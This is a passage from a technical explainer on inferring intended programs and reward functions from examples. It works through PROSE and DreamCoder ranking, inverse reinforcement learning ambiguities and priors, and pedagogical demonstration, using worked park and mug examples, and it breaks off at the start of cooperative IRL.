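PROSE could express the intended program, which puts the constant "Dr. " in front of the name, but it ranked a program that took the "r" from the start of "Rebecca" above it. Its scoring penalised constants, because a program full of constants often just copies the example. It also favoured text from the beginning of the input, because users often want that text.

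The two preferences can together cause a mistake that neither would cause alone, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose a program loses 1 point for each piece it joins and 1.5 points for each constant character, and gains 1 point for extracting the beginning of the input. The intended program joins two pieces and contains four constant characters, counting the space, so it scores −8. The wrong program joins four pieces: "D", the first letter in lower case, ". " and the whole name. It has three constant characters and gets the bonus, so it scores −7.5 and ranks above the intended program. Without the bonus, it would score −8.5 and rank below it. Without the penalty for constants, it would also rank below it, with −3 against −2.

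Tuning the same preferences better may not be enough. When Ellis and Gulwani replaced the hand-written scores with a prior over program structure learned from data, the new model made the same mistake. They concluded that the text of the two programs does not provide a strong enough signal.

### Scoring what a program does

The wrong program reads the "R" of "Rebecca" twice, once for the title and once as part of the name. The programs people want rarely do this. Ellis and Gulwani therefore looked at the execution trace, the sequence of steps a program carries out on a particular input. They checked whether the pieces of text a program extracts overlap, repeat or lie next to each other. Overlaps were a strong sign of a wrong program, and repeats were a weaker one. Adjacent pieces were weak evidence in a program's favour, since people often want to split a text into neighbouring parts. Penalising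 overlaps was enough to correct "Do. Oliver".

The system also scores each program's outputs. Suppose a user completes "[CPT-00350" as "[CPT-00350]". The simpler program adds a bracket to every row, but this turns a later entry, "[CPT-115]", into "[CPT-115]]". A more complex program adds the bracket only where it is missing. To tell them apart, the system runs each candidate on every row, including those the user didn't complete, and looks for patterns that describe the results. It builds the patterns from about 30 kinds of token, such as digits, lower-case letters and common English words. A program loses points if one of its outputs does not fit the pattern of the rest, if it leaves rows empty, or if it produces the same text everywhere.

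Some tokens stand for everyday categories such as names and cities. A user who types "Brenda" beside "Brenda Everroad" probably wants first names. For the input "Cheryl J. Adams and Binnie Phillips", PROSE returned "Cheryl J. Adams and Binnie", while the new system returned "Cheryl".

The complete score gives each program p a probability

P(p | X) ∝ exp(θ · φ(p, X))

where X is the set of all inputs, φ(p, X) is a list of numerical features of the program's text, trace and outputs, and θ is a list of learned weights. The system then adds up the probabilities of all programs that produce the same column of outputs, and chooses the column with the highest total. If one program has a relative weight of 5 and three others have 2 each, the three win when they agree on every row.

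Here a program's weight depends on the inputs, whereas a simplicity prior fixes it before anyone looks at the spreadsheet. For example, "Add a bracket" is a good program when every row in the column lacks a bracket, but it is suspect if some rows already have one.

Ellis and Gulwani tested the system on 447 tasks that transform strings and 488 that extract text from files. For each task, they supplied examples until a correct program appeared among the 1,000 that PROSE scored highest. One example was enough for all the extraction tasks and 91% of the string tasks. They counted a task as a success only if every output was right. The learned models below were tested on tasks outside their training data, whereas PROSE's designers had tuned it by hand to these same data sets.

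| Method | String transformation | Text extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| PROSE, tuned by hand | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| Learned, traces only | 46.1% | not applicable |
| Learned, outputs only | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Learned, program text only | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Learned, all features | 83.5% | 69.2% |

The improvement on strings is substantial, especially since PROSE had the advantage of familiar tasks. On extraction, the full model leads PROSE by only 3.4 percentage points, and its own score has a reported margin of two points. Using outputs alone works almost as well. The model that used only program text solved 77.9% of the string tasks in its training data but 57.9% of new ones, which means that much of what it learned did not apply to new tasks. Outputs gave a more stable signal because they have a simpler structure than programs.

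These percentages measure ranking more than search, since the method of choosing examples guaranteed that a correct program was available. Listing 1,000 candidates also took almost three seconds on average, compared with under half a second for PROSE's first choice. A preference for uniform outputs can lead the system to rank the wrong program first when a user wants an irregular column, such as one with dates in most rows and "unknown" in a few.

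### Libraries of reusable parts

In the "Mark Sipser" example, the ranking of the programs depended on whether the language had a name for the last word. A learner can create such names itself by saving parts of programs that solved earlier tasks. Later programs that use this library of saved parts are shorter, so they have a higher prior.

Lin, Dechter and colleagues (2014) tried this in *Bias reformulation for one-shot function induction* with Metagol_DF, a meta-interpretive learner for string tasks. It first solved every task it could with a single clause, then allowed two clauses for the rest, and so on up to five. At each stage it could reuse predicates it had already invented. One task needed five clauses when learned from scratch, but only one when the system could join two parts of an earlier solution.

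The system was trained on one example per task and tested on four others. When it could write recursive rules, reuse improved accuracy at every limit on program size. Without recursion, the advantage disappeared at five clauses, because the starting operations were strong enough to solve the tasks without reuse. Accuracy reached about 61%.

Flash Fill reached 76% on the same tasks but made some strange errors. After an example that changed "miKe dwIGHT" to "Mike Dwight", it turned "IaN RoDny" into "Man Ddny", apparently because it copied the capital letters from the example. Lin and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 30 because they judged that their system's starting operations could handle them, so the comparison is weak evidence about string tasks in general.

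They also tested 169 people, half of whom saw the text in a cipher that replaced letters with letters and digits with digits. People scored 87% with the cipher and 74% without it, which suggests that familiar words and names do not always help. The meaning of the text may have led people to consider rules that the task did not require. Flash Fill's accuracy fell only slightly with the cipher, to 72%.

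Metagol_DF kept every predicate it learned, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that each one gives the search more options to try at every step. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, chose what to keep by description length. Their system, DreamCoder, looks for a library L that minimises

length of L + total length of the solutions when written with L

Suppose a ten-symbol fragment occurs in 20 solutions, taking up 200 symbols in all. Defining it once under a one-symbol name takes 11 symbols, and using the name 20 times takes another 20, for a total of 31. If the fragment occurs only once, defining and using it takes 12 symbols instead of 10, so DreamCoder does not define it. DreamCoder also rewrites solutions in equivalent forms before comparing them, because two programs can share an idea without sharing any text. It extracted the general function "map", which applies any operation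 to each element of a list, from one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number.

In each cycle, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, improves its library of functions, and then trains a neural network to suggest which functions a new task is likely to need. The network also trains on problems that DreamCoder creates by running random programs built from the library.

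After six cycles on tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder could sort a list with five function calls, in effect by finding the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language. Suppose the starting language has 16 equally probable functions, so that each call takes four bits, and the library doubles this to 32 functions, at five bits each. The sorting program then shrinks from 128 bits to 25, and its prior probability grows by a factor of 2^103. But a program that makes ten calls to old functions grows from 40 bits to 50, which makes it about a thousand times less probable. A library therefore makes tasks that resemble earlier ones easier to solve, and other tasks somewhat harder.

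On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, with ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning a library from 128 automatically generated tasks and 79.6% afterwards. The best system in the competition solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% under those conditions. For tasks of this type, DreamCoder's search accepts a program if it reproduces the examples, so the gain shows mainly that a good library makes such programs easier to find. The gain is weaker evidence that the first program found is the one a user would have wanted.

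Later work has changed what a library is supposed to achieve. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) defines the problem as finding a language in which every training task has some solution, rather than compressing solutions already found. The resulting language may be deliberately less expressive than the original. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) examines how people build libraries one task at a time, without knowing which tasks will come next. It also notes proposals to treat language models as implicit models of human preferences among programs.

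## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

To infer a reward function from behaviour, a learner needs an assumption about how people choose actions, because the reward function itself only assigns numbers. Without that assumption, the learner cannot check a candidate reward function against an example, as it could check a program by running it and comparing the output. Even with the right assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Writing a reward function by hand can also be difficult. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), even a task as simple as inserting a peg, with camera images as input, has a non-trivial reward function.

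### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The simplest example of this ambiguity is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that this reward is always a possible solution, whatever the demonstrator did. Ng and Russell call this kind of ambiguity "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

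Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but adding the same number to every reward can change it. In the park, suppose each step has a reward of −1, the direct path across the lawn takes four steps and the way round takes six. The returns, or total rewards, are then −4 and −6. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, they become 4 and 6, and the longer path becomes the better one. The addition would not change the optimal policy if behaviour never ended, because every policy would then collect the same extra amount.

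A larger family of harmless changes goes by the name of potential shaping. It gives each situation s a number Φ(s), the potential, and replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole walk the added terms cancel, because the walker gains each place's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. If the potential is zero where the walk ends, only −Φ(s₀), for the starting point, remains. The total reward of every walk from the same start changes by the same amount, so the walks keep the same ranking.

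Suppose the way round passes a bench after three steps, and the bench has a potential of 10 while everywhere else has a potential of zero. The walk is short enough to ignore discounting. The six rewards change from −1 each to −1, −1, 9, −11, −1 and −1, but their total is still −6. An observer who read these numbers literally would conclude that the walker loves arriving at the bench and hates leaving it.

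In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves the same thing for demonstrators who choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. Shaping changes the long-run value of every action available in a situation by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that, when rewards depend on the situation and the action, this is essentially the only ambiguity for such demonstrators.

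A demonstrator who never makes a mistake reveals less about the reward function. Any grass cost above 2 makes walking around the grass the best route, so an observer who sees only perfect walks cannot tell whether the cost is 3 or 300. The observer also learns little about places the walker never visits, except that none of them was attractive enough to justify the trip.

### When the environment changes

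Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, then check whether every function in a group would also give the same result in the application. If so, the learner can pick any of them. This is true for most kinds of data when the application is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment.

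Shaped rewards can lead to the wrong choice when the environment changes. Suppose a system has stored the shaped rewards from the park as a table of situations and actions. The entry for "turn left at the junction" is 9, which includes a bonus because that step leads to the bench. The gardeners then reroute the path so that turning left bypasses the bench in the same number of steps. The system still counts the 9 but no longer counts the −11 for leaving the bench. It therefore values the longer route at 4 when the true return is −6, and would send someone who only wants to reach the gate that way. The rerouting would have done no harm if the table had attached the bonus to arriving at the bench.

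When rewards depend on where an action leads, behaviour can also fail to distinguish reward functions that have the same average. Suppose a step onto the lawn ends on firm ground with probability 0.8 and in mud with probability 0.2. A reward function that gives −1 in both cases and one that gives 0 for firm ground and −5 for mud both average −1, so they predict identical behaviour. If heavy rain raises the probability of mud to 0.6, the first average stays at −1 but the second falls to −3, and the two may then predict different behaviour.

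Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any choice of average rewards for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and has exactly those averages in the new environment. If enough consequences change, the old demonstrations provide no guarantees there. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on the next situation. A designer who rules that out avoids this form of the problem, but not the one in the bench example.

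### The widest margin

Ng and Russell's response to degeneracy was to prefer rewards that make the demonstrator's choices look clearly better than the alternatives. Let Q(s, a) be the average total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. If a* is the demonstrator's action in s, their linear program maximises

Σₛ [Q(s, a*) − the highest Q(s, a) among the other actions] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

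while keeping a* optimal everywhere. The bracket is the margin over the next-best action. Since doubling the rewards would double every margin, the program also needs an upper limit on the size of a reward, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain. The last term is an L1 penalty, which charges λ for each unit of reward and so tends to leave most situations with a reward of zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a blog introduction, gives the reason for it: Ng and Russell regarded smaller rewards as simpler.

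The all-zero reward has a margin of zero, so any reward whose margin exceeds its penalty scores higher. But the highest-scoring reward may be far from the true one. In the park example, suppose each ordinary step has a reward of −1, crossing the grass has a reward of −g, and the learner chooses only g. The way round returns −6 and the direct path −4 − g, so the margin is g − 2. Raising g by one adds 1 to the margin and λ to the penalty. The program therefore pushes g to the highest value allowed if λ is below 1, and stops at g = 2, where the two routes tie, if λ is above 1. If the true value of g is 5, neither setting finds it.

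### Noisy choice and maximum entropy

Most later methods assume that people usually, but not always, choose well. The common form of this assumption is

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person approaches perfect choice. The rule allows for random slips but not for systematic ones, and it takes for granted that the person is pursuing the goal rather than teaching it.

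We can treat the choice of route as a single action, with β = 1. If only the gate matters, the direct path returns −4 and going round returns −6, so the probability of going round is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If crossing the grass also lowers the return by 5, the direct path returns −9, and the probability of going round is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95.

Under this rule, the all-zero reward explains the detours poorly, because somebody who cares about nothing would take the detour only half the time. Ten detours in a row have a probability of about 0.001 under that reward and 0.62 under the grass objective.

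Occasional mistakes can also be used to estimate how strongly a person cares. If a walker crosses the lawn once in 21 walks, the odds of going round are 20 to 1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 1 the two returns differ by about 3, which puts the penalty for crossing the grass at about 5. This estimate requires knowing β, because the rule depends only on the product of β and the rewards, and doubling β therefore has the same effect as doubling every reward.

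Maximum entropy IRL derives the same kind of rule in a different way. The learner measures some averages in the demonstrations, such as the number of steps and how often the walker crosses the grass. Many probability distributions over paths have those averages, and the learner picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most uncertain one. If the routes round the left and right of the lawn were equally long, the averages would not distinguish them, so the learner would give them equal probability. In general, the probability of a path rises exponentially with a weighted sum of its measured features, and the weights define the reward.

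The modern version, maximum causal entropy, lets the person react to chance events as they happen. It also replaces Q with a "soft" value that assumes the person will keep choosing noisily. Ordinary planning uses the value of the best next action, while the soft version uses (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). With β = 1, a junction with two onward paths worth −4 each has an ordinary value of −4 and a soft value of −3.3, so the modelled person tends to favour places that keep several good options open.

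Economists had been using the same mathematics under the name "dynamic discrete choice". In their models people always choose the best action, but their rewards include fluctuations that the researcher doesn't see. Kang shows that if these fluctuations follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the resulting behaviour is identical to the noisy kind. However many walks they observed, a researcher couldn't tell whether the one crossing in 21 was a slip or a day on which the walker had a good reason.

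Maximum likelihood gives poor estimates for such a model when there are few demonstrations. After a single detour, the observed frequency of crossing is zero, but any finite grass cost predicts some crossings. A higher cost therefore always fits better, and the estimate grows without limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of demonstrations n grows. But they measure the error only in directions where changing the weights changes the fit. If two features always occur together in the demonstrations, more data makes the estimate of their combined weight more precise but doesn't show how that weight is split between them.

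### Priors over rewards

Bayesian IRL keeps the noisy-choice rule and adds a prior over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of the observed actions, assuming that the expert follows one fixed policy and does not experiment. The expert can be fallible, and the learner does not need to see the whole policy.

A prior keeps the estimated grass cost from growing without limit. One such prior has density proportional to exp(−|g|/2σ), where σ sets how large a cost one expects. After one detour with β = 1, the most probable grass cost is 3.1 if σ is 2, and 4.9 if σ is 10. Both values are sensible, and they differ only because of the prior.

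The logarithm of a Laplacian prior is an L1 penalty. Ramachandran and Amir use this connection to prove that Ng and Russell's widest-margin method is a special case of their own. When the expert is optimal and the learner knows the full policy, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. Its penalty λ therefore encodes a belief about rewards.

They suggest different priors for different problems:

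| Prior | What it expects |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Any reward up to a limit is equally likely |
| Gaussian | Most rewards are small, and very large ones are rare |
| Laplacian | Most rewards are close to zero, but a few may be large |
| Beta | Rewards lie near the bottom or the top of the range, as when a few situations are goals |
| Ising | Neighbouring situations have related rewards |

The first four priors treat each situation separately. The Gaussian and Laplacian priors differ in how they weigh a reward of 4 in one situation against a reward of 1 in each of four situations. The Laplacian prior depends on the sum of the absolute values, which is 4 in both cases, so it gives them the same density. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 depends on the sum of squares, which is 16 for the single reward and 4 for the spread-out one, so it gives the spread-out reward about 400 times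 the density. This makes the Gaussian prior a poor choice for a designer who expects a single goal.

The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, scores pairs of neighbours by the product of their rewards. With a coupling strength of 0.5, two neighbours with rewards of 1 and 1 get about 2.7 times the weight of two with rewards of 1 and −1. Ramachandran and Amir compared this prior with the uniform and Gaussian priors in the adventure games, where it did well.

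Their main comparison with Ng and Russell's method, however, used a uniform prior. They generated random environments with between 10 and 1,000 situations and drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution. The demonstrators were imperfect: one had stopped learning before reaching the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came substantially closer to the true rewards, and the policies it recommended lost less reward. Since the uniform prior contained almost no knowledge of the rewards, the gain must have come from something else, presumably from allowing for mistakes and averaging over many rewards instead of committing to one.

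Computing the posterior requires an optimal policy for each candidate reward considered. The method starts from a random reward and repeatedly proposes a small change to one entry. It accepts every change that raises the posterior and some of those that lower it. Over many steps, it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior weight. A small change in the reward rarely changes the optimal policy much, so the method can update the old policy instead of planning from scratch.

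### How far repeated walks can take the observer

Suppose the observer in the park starts with a probability of 0.9 that the walker cares only about reaching the gate and 0.1 that the walker also wants to spare the grass. With β = 1, the walker goes round with probability 0.12 under the first objective and 0.95 under the second, so each detour multiplies the odds of the grass objective by about 8. Those odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 0.89 to 1 after one detour and 7.1 to 1 after two. The probability of the grass objective therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.47 after one detour and to 0.88 after two.

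The result is sensitive to β. The first detour would raise the probability from 0.10 to only 0.12 with β = 0.1, but to above 0.999 with β = 5. An observer who overestimates the walker's reliability therefore becomes certain far too soon.

A third candidate is that the walker likes the longer route, perhaps for the view across the pond. Missing the view lowers the return by 5, so the direct path again returns −9 and the way round −6. If we split the prior of 0.1 into 0.08 for the grass and 0.02 for the route, the posterior after two detours is 0.70 for the grass, 0.18 for the route and 0.12 for the gate alone. As the detours accumulate, the probability of the gate-only objective approaches 0, and the other two approach 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio between those two stays at 4 to 1 however many walks we observe, because both objectives give every walk the same probability.

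A different prior or a different park would change that ratio. For example, if the gardeners paved a strip across the lawn, the direct path would no longer damage any grass.

| Objective | Returns before paving (direct, round) | Probability of going round | Returns after paving (direct, round) | Probability of going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gate | −4, −6 | 0.12 | −4, −6 | 0.12 |
| Gate and grass | −9, −6 | 0.95 | −4, −6 | 0.12 |
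| Gate and this route | −9, −6 | 0.95 | −9, −6 | 0.95 |

A single walk where there is a paved strip distinguishes between the grass and route explanations better than any number of walks in the old park. Walking along the strip moves the odds of grass to route from 4:1 to about 74:1, while another trip round the edge would move them to about 1:2.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general method. Their learner chooses the environments in which it watches the agent. The situations and actions stay fixed, but the learner can set any transition probabilities. Amin and Singh show that a logarithmic number of such experiments is enough to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar conclusion for noisy demonstrators.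 If the same reward governs behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, the observer can recover it up to a constant.

Nobody can rebuild a park at will, and few people will take part in one experiment after another. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh) considers a more natural arrangement, in which a system acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person gives a demonstration only after the system has surprised them by acting badly, and the aim is to keep the number of surprises low. The tasks themselves provide new environments, so nobody has to build them, but the person must put up with a mistake before each demonstration.

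Other kinds of data may narrow down the reward function less than one would hope. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But they also observe that, within a single environment, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguity.

### Keeping a set of rewards

A learner can also keep every reward that fits the demonstrations, called the feasible reward set, and put off choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, extends the idea to several imperfect demonstrators. The designer states how far from optimal each demonstrator might be. Each statement puts a limit on the rewards, and the learner keeps those that satisfy all the limits.

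Even a poor demonstrator can help us infer the grass cost, g. Suppose one person goes round the lawn, and we trust them to be within 1 point of the best possible return. If g is below 2, going round is 2 − g points worse than crossing, so g must be at least 1. Another person cuts across, and we trust them only to be within 3 points. If g is above 2, crossing is g − 2 points worse than going round, so g can be at most 5. The two demonstrations together put g between 1 and 5, although neither person needs to have acted optimally.

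Kim and colleagues prove that, if the stated limits are true, adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each leading to another square. Each demonstrator understood one portal and ignored the others. The researchers measured how far the policy that was best under the true reward fell short under the learned reward, a shortfall that would be zero if the learned reward were right. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For maximum entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted a reward to the average of twenty demonstrators who were each mostly wrong. The comparison fixed β at 1 for everyone, so it is weak evidence about maximum entropy methods that estimate each demonstrator's skill.

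The set never shrinks to a single reward, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every demonstrator optimal and so always stays in the set. To select one, Kim and colleagues maximise the gap between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that they know, or assume, to be much worse. This is again a margin, but the background knowledge is now used to choose the baseline. The limits on each demonstrator's mistakes are also background knowledge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

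### Features and sparsity

Designers usually restrict the possible rewards before ranking them, much as the designers of Flash Fill restricted its language. They write the reward as a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as steps taken, grass crossed and arrival at the gate. This removes most shaped rewards, since a bonus for reaching the bench and a penalty for leaving it cannot be expressed without a feature for the bench. But it can also exclude the correct reward. If the list has a feature for grass but none for the view, a walker who enjoys the view will appear to care about grass.

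Some methods try to learn to separate the reward from the shaping instead. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of an imitating policy, and trains the policy to fool it. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), in which g is meant to become the reward and h the potential. According to Kang, a perfectly trained classifier recovers only log P(a | s), how much more attractive the expert found one action than another, which can already be estimated from how often the expert takes each action. The reward itself can be separated from the shaping only if it depends on the situation alone, actions have certain outcomes, the situations are connected in a suitable way and training reached an exact equilibrium.

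Sparsity priors favour rewards with few parts. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores, becomes thirsty and later goes home. Such rewards are even more ambiguous than fixed ones, because the observer could explain each step by a new reward. Their algorithm therefore finds the explanation with the fewest changes. It works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour before starting another. They prove that this gives the minimum number of changes.

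On a grid of 25 squares where the reward changed five times in 50 steps, the algorithm found all five changes when it had the exact policy. When it had only demonstrations, it needed 8 million to do as well. With one million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only about one. It never found too many changes, as one would want from a preference for simplicity, but a reward with too few changes is still wrong.

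In another experiment, Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward at every time step was a combination of a few unknown features. The method recovered two features, one for the home square and one for the water. They then transferred the learned reward to grids with new walls or with squares that were hard to leave. The resulting policy was close to optimal in both and beat two earlier methods, including maximum entropy IRL with the true features supplied. They gave the learner the expert's exact policy for this test, so the result shows that a good structural prior can identify a reward that transfers, but not whether it can do so from a few demonstrations.

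### Goals written as formulas

Some objectives are awkward to express as a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current situation. Someone laying a table may want the plate put down before the bowl that goes on top of it. A reward can capture this only if the description of the situation includes what has already happened. Temporal logic can express such conditions with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "not until". In the park, one formula might be "always off the grass, and eventually at the gate".

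Ankit Shah and colleagues infer formulas of this kind in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018). Their prior builds a formula from templates for conditions that must hold throughout, events that must happen at some point, and constraints on their order. They reported more than 90% similarity between the inferred and true formulas, both in an artificial task and in laying a real table.

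The likelihood can favour strict formulas over loose ones. With four objects there are 24 possible orders, and 12 of them follow the rule that the plate goes before the bowl. If people choose at random among the orders they find acceptable, each of those 12 orders has a probability of 1/12 when the rule holds and 1/24 when any order will do. Three demonstrations that follow the rule therefore favour it by 8 to 1. The learner can get this evidence without seeing any incorrect demonstrations.

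But the inference depends on the person varying the details that don't matter to the objective. If someone lays the table in the same order every day out of habit, three demonstrations favour the full sequence over "any order" by 13,824 to 1.

### Giving the learner part of the reward

A designer often knows some of the objective already. Economists have long used a strict form of this knowledge, treating the reward of one "anchor" action as known in each situation. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model. With one anchor per situation, a known discount factor and the noisy-choice rule, the whole reward function is identifiable. As Kang explains, the frequencies of the actions give the differences between their values, the anchor's known reward fixes the level of those values in each situation, and subtracting the value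 of what comes next leaves the immediate reward.

Stuart Armstrong's "goal completion" is a looser version of the idea, meant for AI systems. The designer states part of the goal, and the system infers the rest from what people do. In his 2016 example, a rocket must carry a passenger to a space station as fast as possible. The designer specifies the destination and the need for speed but doesn't think to mention that hard acceleration kills the passenger, so the system has to work that out from human flights.

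The park calculations are an example of goal completion because they took the penalty for a step as given and inferred only the penalty for the grass. Knowing the step penalty narrows the search considerably, but it does not determine whether the grass or the view explains the behaviour, because either would complete the goal equally well.

An error in the given part of the reward function also causes an error in the inferred part. Suppose the walker enjoys walking, so that steps carry no penalty, and crosses the lawn once in 21 walks. The values of the two routes must then differ by 3, so the true penalty for the grass is 3. A learner that assumes a penalty of 1 per step will infer a grass penalty of 5, and its predictions for this park will be perfect. But in a park where the way round takes ten steps, it will value the direct path at −9 and the way round at −10, so it will cross the lawn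 where the walker would have gone round.

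## What the learner assumes about the demonstrator

The noisy-choice rule describes how reliably people act on an objective, but not why a demonstrator chose to demonstrate one case rather than another. A learner needs an assumption about this too, because the same two demonstrations can be strong evidence for a narrow objective or no evidence at all, depending on how the cases were chosen.

### Two red mugs

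Suppose a room holds 12 objects, including four mugs, two of which are red. Somebody demonstrates how to tidy up by putting a red mug on a shelf. They then return it to its place, choose again from all 12 objects, and again put a red mug on the shelf. The objective might cover only red mugs, all mugs, or everything in the room.

If the demonstrator picks at random from the objects that the objective covers, the probability of picking a particular red mug is 1/2 under "red mugs", 1/4 under "all mugs" and 1/12 under "everything". Squaring these for two draws gives likelihoods of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/144. With equal priors, the posterior is 0.78 for red mugs, 0.20 for all mugs and 0.02 for everything. In general, if a candidate covers k objects, n demonstrations that fit it have a likelihood of 1/kⁿ, so every demonstration that fits both a small and a large candidate makes the small one more probable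 relative to the large one. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called this effect the size principle.

A prior can outweigh this for a while. Few people want only their red mugs put away, so a designer might choose priors of 0.1 for red mugs, 0.6 for all mugs and 0.3 for everything. The posteriors are then 0.39, 0.58 and 0.03. A third red mug would make red mugs the more probable objective, at 0.57 compared with 0.43 for all mugs.

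Now suppose a friend who doesn't know the objective picks objects from the whole room, and the demonstrator only shows what should happen to each one. The probability that the friend picks two red mugs is 1/36 whatever the objective is, and all three objectives put the mugs on the shelf. The likelihoods are equal, so the posterior equals the prior. The same reasoning applies to a spreadsheet user who fills in the first row because it is at the top, since the choice of row doesn't depend on the program. In the table-laying example, however, the odds of 8 to 1 for putting the plate down first came from the size principle, applied to acceptable orders instead of objects.

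A learner that wrongly applies the size principle may never discover the mistake. If half the mugs are red and the demonstrator takes whatever is nearest, the red mugs may be chosen only because they are closer. Ten such demonstrations would still multiply the learner's odds of "red mugs" over "all mugs" by 1,024.

### Choosing demonstrations to teach

A teacher looks for demonstrations that rule out rival objectives. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of teaching somebody what "even numbers" means. If a teacher drew three even numbers at random with replacement, the sequences 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 would be equally probable. But the first would probably lead a beginner to think that the rule was "the number 2". Their model of a teacher is

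P(d | o) ∝ P_learner(o | d)^α

where d is a demonstration, o is the true objective, and P_learner(o | d) is the weight that a learner would give to o after seeing d. This learner takes the demonstrator for an ordinary person who is just doing the task. At α = 0, the teacher chooses at random among the available demonstrations, and the larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours informative ones.

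In the mug example, with α = 1 and equal priors, a teacher who wants all mugs on the shelf can show 16 ordered pairs of mugs. Four of these pairs contain only red mugs and would leave the learner with a weight of 0.20 on the true objective. The other 12 would raise it to 0.90. If the teacher picks each pair in proportion to these weights, the probability of showing two red mugs is about 0.07, compared with 0.25 for a random choice. A teacher who means red mugs has nothing else to show. Two red mugs are therefore stronger evidence for "red mugs" when they come from a teacher:

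| How the demonstrator chose the objects | Red mugs | All mugs | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the objective | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| At random from those the objective covers | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| In order to teach | 0.94 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |

Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach in this way. In their first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. They could reach one goal by going up and then right, or by going right and then up, but the second route begins like a route to a different goal. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while others, the teaching group, earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the teaching group took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The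 teaching group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe or carry a two-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching visited a wider variety of safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm that did not account for teaching. It inferred the true rewards more accurately from the teaching paths.

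The two groups won about the same number of points, so teaching took the participants extra time but barely affected their scores. The experiment doesn't show how much reward people would give up to make their objective clearer.

### When both sides share the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model in which a person and a robot play a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it sees somebody making coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person. Because the robot will act on what it learns, the person has a reason to teach it, even though teaching isn't a separate part of the objective.

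They illustrate this with a person who makes two office supplies and a robot that then makes many more. The person can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can make 90 of either kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ.

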